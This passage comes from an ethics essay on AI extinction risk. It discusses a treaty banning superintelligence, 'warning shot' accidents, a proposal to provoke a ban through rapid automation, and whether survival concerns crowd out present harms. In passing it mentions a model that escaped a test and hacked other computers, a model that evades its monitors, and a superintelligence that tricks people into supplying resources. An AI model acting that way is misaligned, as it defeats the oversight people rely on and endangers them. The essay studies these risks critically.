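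| Is the measure necessary? | Probably, if nobody can make superintelligence safe and no country will stop alone | Doubtful, because the company could publish true evidence |
| Is it proportionate? | It delays benefits and limits research, but leaves existing AI in use | It deprives the public of the facts it needs to judge the danger |
| Is it likely to work? | Uncertain, and it depends on the United States and China | Unlikely to last, because someone may expose the lie |
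| Is it a last resort? | Governments could start with weaker measures and add to them | No, because the company could first stop its own work |
| Does someone with authority decide? | Governments, though some don't represent their citizens | No |

The ban does fairly well, except on imminence. A bomber on its way to a city is an imminent threat, whereas superintelligence may be one year away or twenty. A ban also has to come before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control every use of it too. A better test is whether the last good chance to prevent the disaster is near. Bostrom points out that governments can take decades to agree on anything difficult, and that they have still not removed the threat of nuclear war after decades of effort. But this looser test is easier to abuse, because a campaigner can always say that the last chance is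 now.

Whether the ban is proportionate depends on how long it lasts. Each year it continues, more people die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. The authors suggest lifting it once researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years and agree that their methods work. They admit that a government could misuse powers to track chips and researchers, but reply that without a ban, perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling superintelligence, a far greater concentration of power. This is a good reply only if superintelligence is close. The ban would also need lasting public support, which Shulman and Thornley require of anything a government does for the sake of survival.

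The use of force is the hardest part of such a treaty to defend. If a country outside the treaty started a forbidden project and ignored sanctions, members might consider sabotaging or attacking its data centres. If that country had nuclear weapons, an attack could start a war that might itself end civilization. Members would need strong evidence of what a data centre was being used for, and sabotaging its power supply would be much easier to justify than hitting it with a missile.

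The staged accident fails nearly every test, and it might not make a ban more likely. Suppose that governments have a 20% chance of adopting a ban without the staged accident, a 30% chance if they believe the accident was real, and a 5% chance if someone exposes it. If *d* is the probability of exposure, the chance of a ban is 0.30(1 − *d*) + 0.05*d*, which falls below 20% once *d* is more than 40%. Exposure is probably more likely than that, because many employees would know the truth and the ban has to last for decades. After being exposed, the deception would also keep people from believing a real warning.

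Lies that hide danger are unjustified for similar reasons. A regulator needs to see a developer's dangerous results to judge whether the developer is careful, so the developer can't justify hiding one by claiming that only its own careful work can save humanity. Keeping a recipe for a pathogen out of a public report is different, because the developer can openly say that it has left something out and show the recipe to government inspectors.

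### Waiting for an accident

A real accident might lead to a ban without the deception involved in staging one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think that a ban faces three obstacles. People disagree about whether AI threatens humanity; companies and governments find the technology tempting; and each competitor gains by continuing development while everyone shares the risk. Public debate might overcome these obstacles, and so might AI systems that persuade us to stop. But a serious accident, which they call a "warning shot", could alarm everyone at once and show governments which AI capability to ban.

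To stop or slow AI development, an accident would have to be big enough to frighten people, clearly the fault of an AI system, and hard to dismiss as a flaw that engineers could fix. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant made it much harder to build reactors in the United States, although it injured nobody. But cars kill over a million people a year, and governments haven't banned them.

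Cappelen and Hawthorne also helped devise the argument about the climber's chalk, and the three philosophers reach a similar conclusion. They imagine a safety device that stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody is alarmed and development continues. Some years later, a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. Preventing smaller accidents may therefore make extinction more likely. They suggest putting more effort into "accident leveraging", which means using an accident or near-accident to secure a ban. They add that people who take this idea seriously may have reason to prefer laws that make companies pay for damage afterwards to laws that require a licence before release, because licences would prevent more accidents.

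In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be necessary. They also doubt that accidents would lead to a ban. Companies would describe a small accident as a glitch, a very large one might come too late, and a system that hid its intentions until it was powerful would give no warning.

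Sterri and Skjelbred propose using anger about lost jobs instead. If AI replaced workers quickly, unions in many countries might demand a ban, and small businesses might join them. Gradual change wouldn't have this effect, because people would find other work or blame themselves. They therefore suggest that people worried about extinction might support faster automation for a while and oppose policies that soften its effects. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write. They admit that this is "ethically dubious", but consider it better than letting accidents happen, which they place closer to terrorism. They argue that employers are normally justified in replacing workers with machines because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run.

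The defence that automation is acceptable because workers or their children will eventually be richer doesn't fit their plan, which is to speed up automation in order to provoke a ban on the technology that would make them richer. Sterri and Skjelbred recognize that nobody would trust a campaigner who had helped to cause the job losses, so one group would have to speed up automation while another organized the workers. Sterri and Skjelbred leave open whether this could work without becoming public. A plan that fails once the workers learn of it is manipulation, even if nobody tells an outright lie. It could also backfire, because mass unemployment might bring authoritarian governments to power or drive skilled people to misuse AI.

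In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that they never supported causing accidents, but want people to be ready to act on those that happen. They also deny that they would be "allowing" accidents in the morally relevant sense, which typically applies when someone who is expected to help knows that he could have prevented the harm. They know of no case in which fear of job losses led to a permanent ban on automation. The Luddites, English textile workers who fought the new machines in the nineteenth century, failed. The best counterexample they can find is New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Angry workers in the United States would also have little influence on China, and the more an economy relies on AI, the harder AI is to give up.

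The reply answers the charge of terrorism, since there is nothing wrong with having a draft law ready for the day after an accident, as fire-safety campaigners do. But the reply doesn't fully answer the ethical objection, because of the earlier remark about licences. We expect regulators to prevent accidents. If they chose the weaker system because it would let more accidents through, they would be sacrificing the victims to influence everyone else, even if they couldn't identify them in advance.

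### Who decides that there is an emergency?

People judge badly in emergencies, when they are frightened and short of time. They may overlook a milder option or make things worse, and they often keep emergency powers too long. Bostrom notes that many scientists on the Manhattan Project justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but kept working on it after Germany's defeat.

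Views about AI have changed quickly too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne quote an April 2024 interview in which Amodei said, "Right now, we don't have an emergency." Less than two and a half years later, he was asking the whole industry to slow down. He may have been right both times, but a company that breaks a rule because of such a judgement may change its mind only after the damage is done.

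The philosopher Brian Orend, whose work Sandin discusses, proposes that anyone who takes emergency measures should announce them and ask other countries for help. This gives outsiders a chance to point out mistakes. Sandin replies that publicity can make the measures fail, since the farmers in his example might flee if they heard what was coming. He is right about the farmers, but an AI company rarely has this excuse, because most of what it could do to reduce the danger, such as stopping a training run, works just as well in public.

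Rivals can also use the same danger to justify opposite acts. Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, considers whether our enemies could invoke a supreme emergency as well as we could. Something similar already happens with AI. On the safer-hands argument, a careful company should build superintelligence because others would do it worse, while supporters of a ban cite the same danger as a reason to stop everyone. If each side were allowed to lie, steal or sabotage whenever it sincerely believed that humanity was at stake, two companies that distrusted each other might both do so, and both would have less time for safety. Nobody should claim a permission they would be afraid to give their rivals. A public law passes this test much more easily than a private decision to break the law.

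Governments seldom need such permission, since ordinary law already allows strong measures against grave dangers. For example, the American government inspects nuclear facilities, controls exports of sensitive technology and restricts the publication of nuclear research, as noted in the paper proposing the draft treaty. Several constitutions also provide for exceptional measures in a crisis, as Sandin notes. An official who closes an unsafe reactor doesn't override the operator's rights, because nobody has a right to run an unsafe reactor. Similarly, a law against training superintelligence before anyone can show that it is safe would enforce the developer's existing duty not to endanger people recklessly.

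This reply doesn't cover everything in the treaty. A researcher who writes down an idea at home endangers nobody directly, so a ban on her work restricts a freedom she really has, and governments should keep the ban as narrow as they can. An attack on a country that never signed would need the kind of justification Walzer was looking for. A developer that fears extinction rarely faces such a choice, because it can stop its own work, publish what it knows and ask for legislation without lying or breaking the law.

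## Does concern for survival crowd out present harms?

A developer can neglect a duty without lying or breaking the law. It might put its best researchers on the danger of extinction and leave nobody to fix a medical chatbot that gives Black patients worse advice. Critics of AI companies fear this kind of neglect, but they often combine it with other complaints about talk of extinction:

- It diverts attention and money from people whom AI is harming now.
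- It rests on values that most people don't share.
- It helps AI companies to advertise their products or win favourable regulation.
- It concerns a danger too speculative to give anyone duties.

These complaints need separate answers. A warning that works as good advertising can still be true, and people with unusual values can be right about a danger to everyone.

### How extinction might displace other concerns

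In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) compare warnings about AI to a Buddhist tale in which a falling fruit convinces a hare that the earth is ending, and the other animals join its stampede. They think extinction is so dramatic that people give it too much weight and overlook the harm AI already does. In a preliminary study, for example, GPT-4 recommended different diagnoses and treatments depending on a patient's race or gender. Racially biased systems have also influenced arrests, sentences and parole. Jecker and her colleagues want a "wide-angle lens" that takes in both extinction and these present harms, with special attention to groups that are already disadvantaged.

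In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain how concern about extinction could divert attention and resources from present harms. Legislatures pass only so many laws a year, researchers can't study everything, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. Extinction has an advantage in competing for attention and resources because almost any other problem looks small beside it. Richards and colleagues therefore think giving priority to extinction may weaken work on known harms, but not the other way round.

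### What happens when people read about extinction

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was to happen within ten years, and how much it would matter.

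The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines, in points on the scale.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

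Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and anyone who tests that many will find some effects by chance. After they corrected for this, only the increases of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.18 were clearly significant.

Only one of the figures in the last three rows is negative, whereas all of them should be if concern about extinction crowded out concern about present harms. In May, the extinction headlines lowered the impact participants expected from present harms by 0.42 points, but this effect narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in June. Participants also consistently thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

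This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss bias or misinformation. It can't show what years of such headlines do, or how they affect ministers, donors and executives. Participants could call both dangers serious, but a legislature with time for one bill has to choose between them. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms harder to see.

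Studies of persuasion suggest that warnings about extinction are rather bad at holding the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that campaigns about extinction had not mobilized people for long, and that concern rose when messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports on focus groups held with American conservatives and liberals in summer 2026. The most convincing case for safety rules began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to the OpenAI model that escaped a test and hacked others, and only then to catastrophe. Focus groups are weak evidence, but in this message present and future harms supported each other.

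### Laws and research

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) looks at what politicians did while extinction was in the news. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim that extinction distracts from present harms is largely unsupported, although they accept that some trade-offs exist. Uuk is not a neutral judge, because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a pause. These few examples also can't show what politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

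Experts also worry about many different risks. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to choose the three kinds of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025–2030, no more than 27% of the experts chose any one kind. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, followed by the concentration of power and by disinformation.

Research on present harms has also continued. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) classified 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. They found 2,959 purely about ethics (present harms such as bias), 2,874 purely about safety (the control of powerful systems), and 609 that combined the two. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, so the two groups of researchers seem to ignore each other more than they crowd each other out.

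Present harms get even less attention in the AI companies' own research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and left the study of bias to academics. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medicine, finance and misinformation.

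This supports the complaint that developers neglect present harms, but not the claim that fear of extinction is the reason. The universities' share was only 6%, and Strauss and colleagues mainly blame commercial incentives. A company has little reason to publish research showing that its product hurts customers. If Strauss and colleagues are right, companies would probably neglect this work even if nobody there had ever worried about extinction.

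### Whose values the field relies on

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) call the study of human extinction "commendable and overdue", but they object to its dominant approach, which they call techno-utopian. They say this approach combines three uncommon beliefs: total utilitarianism, a strong form of longtermism, and the idea that it would be very valuable for humans to become something more than human.

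They think researchers have built these beliefs into the definition of existential risk. On Bostrom's account, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology. Few people would put such a peaceful future in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and only some of those are total utilitarians.

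Cremer and Kemp also criticize the field's methods. They say it treats new technology as inevitable, relies on expected value even when nobody knows the probabilities, and studies threats one at a time. Specialists in other disasters also ask who is exposed and how vulnerable they are. Bad methods create what Cremer and Kemp call "response risk", the danger that measures against a catastrophe do more harm than good. They want researchers to separate the study of how extinction could happen from the study of what would make it bad, and to let the public deliberate about which risks are worth taking.

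The criticism succeeds against a company that promises to protect humanity's "potential", because that promise implicitly makes a choice about what the future should contain, which nobody has asked the company to make. It has little force against a duty not to kill people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that in July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. Few of them can have been total utilitarians. Agreement was lower among Harvard undergraduates, at about 40% in 2024.

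People can also care about later generations for other reasons. Jecker and colleagues describe African traditions that regard past, present and future people as one community. These traditions may permit some partiality towards people alive now, so they support concern for survival without treating the present as a small fraction of an enormous total.

### Warnings that sell the product

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, explains how a warning about AI can work as advertising. Saying that AI could end civilization also suggests that it can handle everyday tasks such as answering email. Investors have put enormous sums into AI, and only an extraordinarily powerful technology could justify them. Serazio, a professor of communication, accepts that the risks may be real and that the people who describe them may not intend to sell anything.

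Other critics are less generous. After Coxon resigned, Ball complained in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that journalists hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. Ball thinks the industry has taught the public to believe in brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses "deep hype" to mean promises to transform civilization at some indefinite date. Because nobody can check such promises now, they can keep attracting investment for years. They also present private companies as the natural guardians of everyone's future.

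Critics disagree about what the companies want from governments. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which Swoboda and colleagues discuss, said that doomsday stories weaken the case for regulation. Others suspect the companies of wanting regulation that small rivals can't afford. A company could want both if it welcomed an expensive licence for future systems but fought any liability for what its products do today.

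A claim can serve the person who makes it and still be true. A doctor who owns a pharmacy profits when she tells you that you are ill, but you may still be ill, so it makes sense to ask a doctor who doesn't own one. Some people who warn about AI are independent academics, and Coxon criticized a company in which he still held shares. Swoboda and colleagues add that industries with dangerous products, such as tobacco, have usually played down the danger.

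Readers might also suspect the motives of people who dismiss the risk. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the essay calling the existential risk an illusion, is a vice president at Google, which would benefit if regulators believed him. That doesn't refute his arguments, just as Anthropic's share price doesn't refute Hubinger's.

The advertising objection gives people a good reason not to treat a company's own warning as strong evidence. Jecker and colleagues also have a point that companies with money at stake have a conflict of interest when they offer ethical guidance. A developer should not decide which dangers of its product the public talks about.

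### Whether the danger is too speculative

Richards and colleagues, who wrote soon after the 2023 statement on extinction, think AI would have to pass several visible stages before it could exterminate us. Because it depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, it would have reason to keep us alive until machines could do all the mining, shipping and building. To kill large numbers of people directly, it would need weapons that governments could refuse to give it. Since people could step in at each stage, Richards and colleagues support some research on the risk of extinction but deny that the risk should be a global priority. They compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which is possible but so unlikely that we spend little on preventing it.

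They also suspect that most AI researchers don't really believe in the danger, because researchers who did would want to stop all AI research. That inference looks weak now that people such as Hubinger have said they believe in the danger and continued their research.

Swoboda and colleagues think the later stages offer little protection, since a superintelligence might earn money on financial markets and persuade or trick people into giving it what it needed. They have more confidence in intervening at the earliest opportunity, before anyone builds such a system. But developers control that opportunity. If humanity's safety depends on somebody stopping in time, the argument gives developers a duty to stop and doesn't excuse them from worrying.

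In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) replies to critics who dismiss the danger as speculative. The title means that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. In January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals on the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets fail. Their managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

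Price suggests that the risk of extinction from AI should be, very roughly, no higher than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which is about one in 10 million. That is 30 times stricter than the limit Compton reportedly set for the atomic bomb. Even someone who thinks this limit is too strict can accept that dismissing a danger to everyone requires great confidence. Developers seldom know exactly what to fix when a danger is uncertain, but it can still oblige them to investigate before they go further.

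Jecker and colleagues argue that it is inconsistent to halt AI because of the risk of extinction while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections. This is a fair criticism of a government, but a developer is responsible for the danger of its own product, whatever governments do about other risks.

### Safeguards that help with both

Many precautions don't require anyone to choose between present and future harms. Testing a model before release can reveal that it misdiagnoses women and that it helps people design pathogens. If companies have to report incidents, the same regulator can learn about invented medical advice and about a model that evades its monitors. Liability is useless after an extinction, but making a company pay for its mistakes gives it a reason to build careful habits while those mistakes are small. A blog post, *Worries about AI are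 usually complements not substitutes*, makes the general claim in its title.

Society can also prepare for harms that developers fail to prevent. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) sorts such preparations by whether they avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage, and applies these categories to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call such preparation "the most neglected component" of our defences. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that people and organizations will set. They also expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on aligning every model or keeping models from people who would misuse them.

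Kapoor and his colleagues had a reason to call resilience neglected, because they were announcing a new organization that will work on it. But Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* also describes resilience as relatively neglected by philanthropists. OpenAI's founders once thought safety depended mainly on alignment, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* now describes alignment as only part of what safety requires.

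Resilience is attractive because much of it is useful whatever happens. Faster vaccine production would save lives in an epidemic whether the germ came from a bat, a terrorist or an AI system. But resilience works best against disasters that leave people able to recover, and a superintelligence trying to defeat our defences might succeed. The public also pays for much of it, and a developer that contributes still has to avoid causing disasters.

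### A conflict that remains

Companies create some of the apparent conflicts between preventing extinction and reducing present harms. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on making its models more capable and $100 million on making them safe. Its safety team can't afford both to study loss of control and to correct biased diagnoses. The team has to choose, but the company could double the team's budget by moving 1% of its capabilities spending.

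Whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, is harder to settle with money. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, study it and retrain it. Richards and colleagues accept that limits on publication make sense if the aim is to prevent an AI system from escaping human control. But they warn that such limits may make AI less transparent and help a few companies monopolize it.

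Suppose a health service in Mozambique wants to use a company's model. Jecker and colleagues note that about 90% of people there lack internet access, so developers' data contain very little about them, and the model makes more mistakes with local patients. If the health service had the model's weights, it could correct the mistakes itself, and the company couldn't later raise the price or cut off access. But the company can't take the weights back once it publishes them, and tests show that the model can also help someone create a deadly pathogen and that anyone with the weights could remove its safeguards.

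The company should keep the weights private. Publishing them would put everyone in danger, including the patients in Mozambique. Withholding them denies the health service a benefit, but the company can largely provide it in other ways. It could retrain the model with the health service on its own computers, and guarantee access and a fair price for many years. It could also let independent researchers look for bias and publish whatever they find. The health service would still depend on a foreign company, which is a real loss. The company also shouldn't sell the model for diagnosing local patients until it works properly for them.

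Whether the company should keep the weights private depends on the test results. If the model had no dangerous abilities, the company couldn't use extinction as an excuse for secrecy. If somebody had already published an equally capable model, withholding this one would protect hardly anybody. And if Kapoor and colleagues are right about how widely such models will spread, withholding mostly gains time, which helps only if people use it to strengthen their defences. This reasoning applies even without a risk of extinction, because a pathogen that could kill a million people would also be reason enough to keep the weights private.

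### Whether survival may come first

A company whose biased model misdiagnoses patients is harming them by its own act. Like any manufacturer, it has a duty to fix the fault or withdraw the product, warn its users, and compensate anyone it has hurt. Someone who only counts lives might say that eight billion people always outweigh those patients. But research on extinction doesn't release the company from that duty, just as donating to flood defences doesn't entitle a dairy to sell contaminated milk. If the company can't afford both the research and the repair, it can stop selling the product.

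Companies have more freedom in deciding whether to address harms they didn't cause. A developer that has met its obligations to the people its own products affect may spend its charitable money on preventing extinction, even if the same money could have retrained workers who lost their jobs to another firm's software.

Survival can also come first temporarily in an emergency. If a model has escaped from a test and is breaking into other computers, engineers may set aside their work on a medical product's biased diagnoses to help contain it. The company should switch off the product in the meantime and return to the patients afterwards. Roytburg and Miller use the phrase "deferred justice" for the worry that fairness will have to wait until future dangers are gone. The risk of extinction will never fall to zero, so a company that waited for that would never help the people it is harming now.

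Developers are also in a weak position to argue that a danger they are creating should take priority over present harms. A driver who speeds towards a crowd can't excuse hitting a cyclist by saying he was concentrating on avoiding the crowd. He should have slowed down, which would have protected them all.
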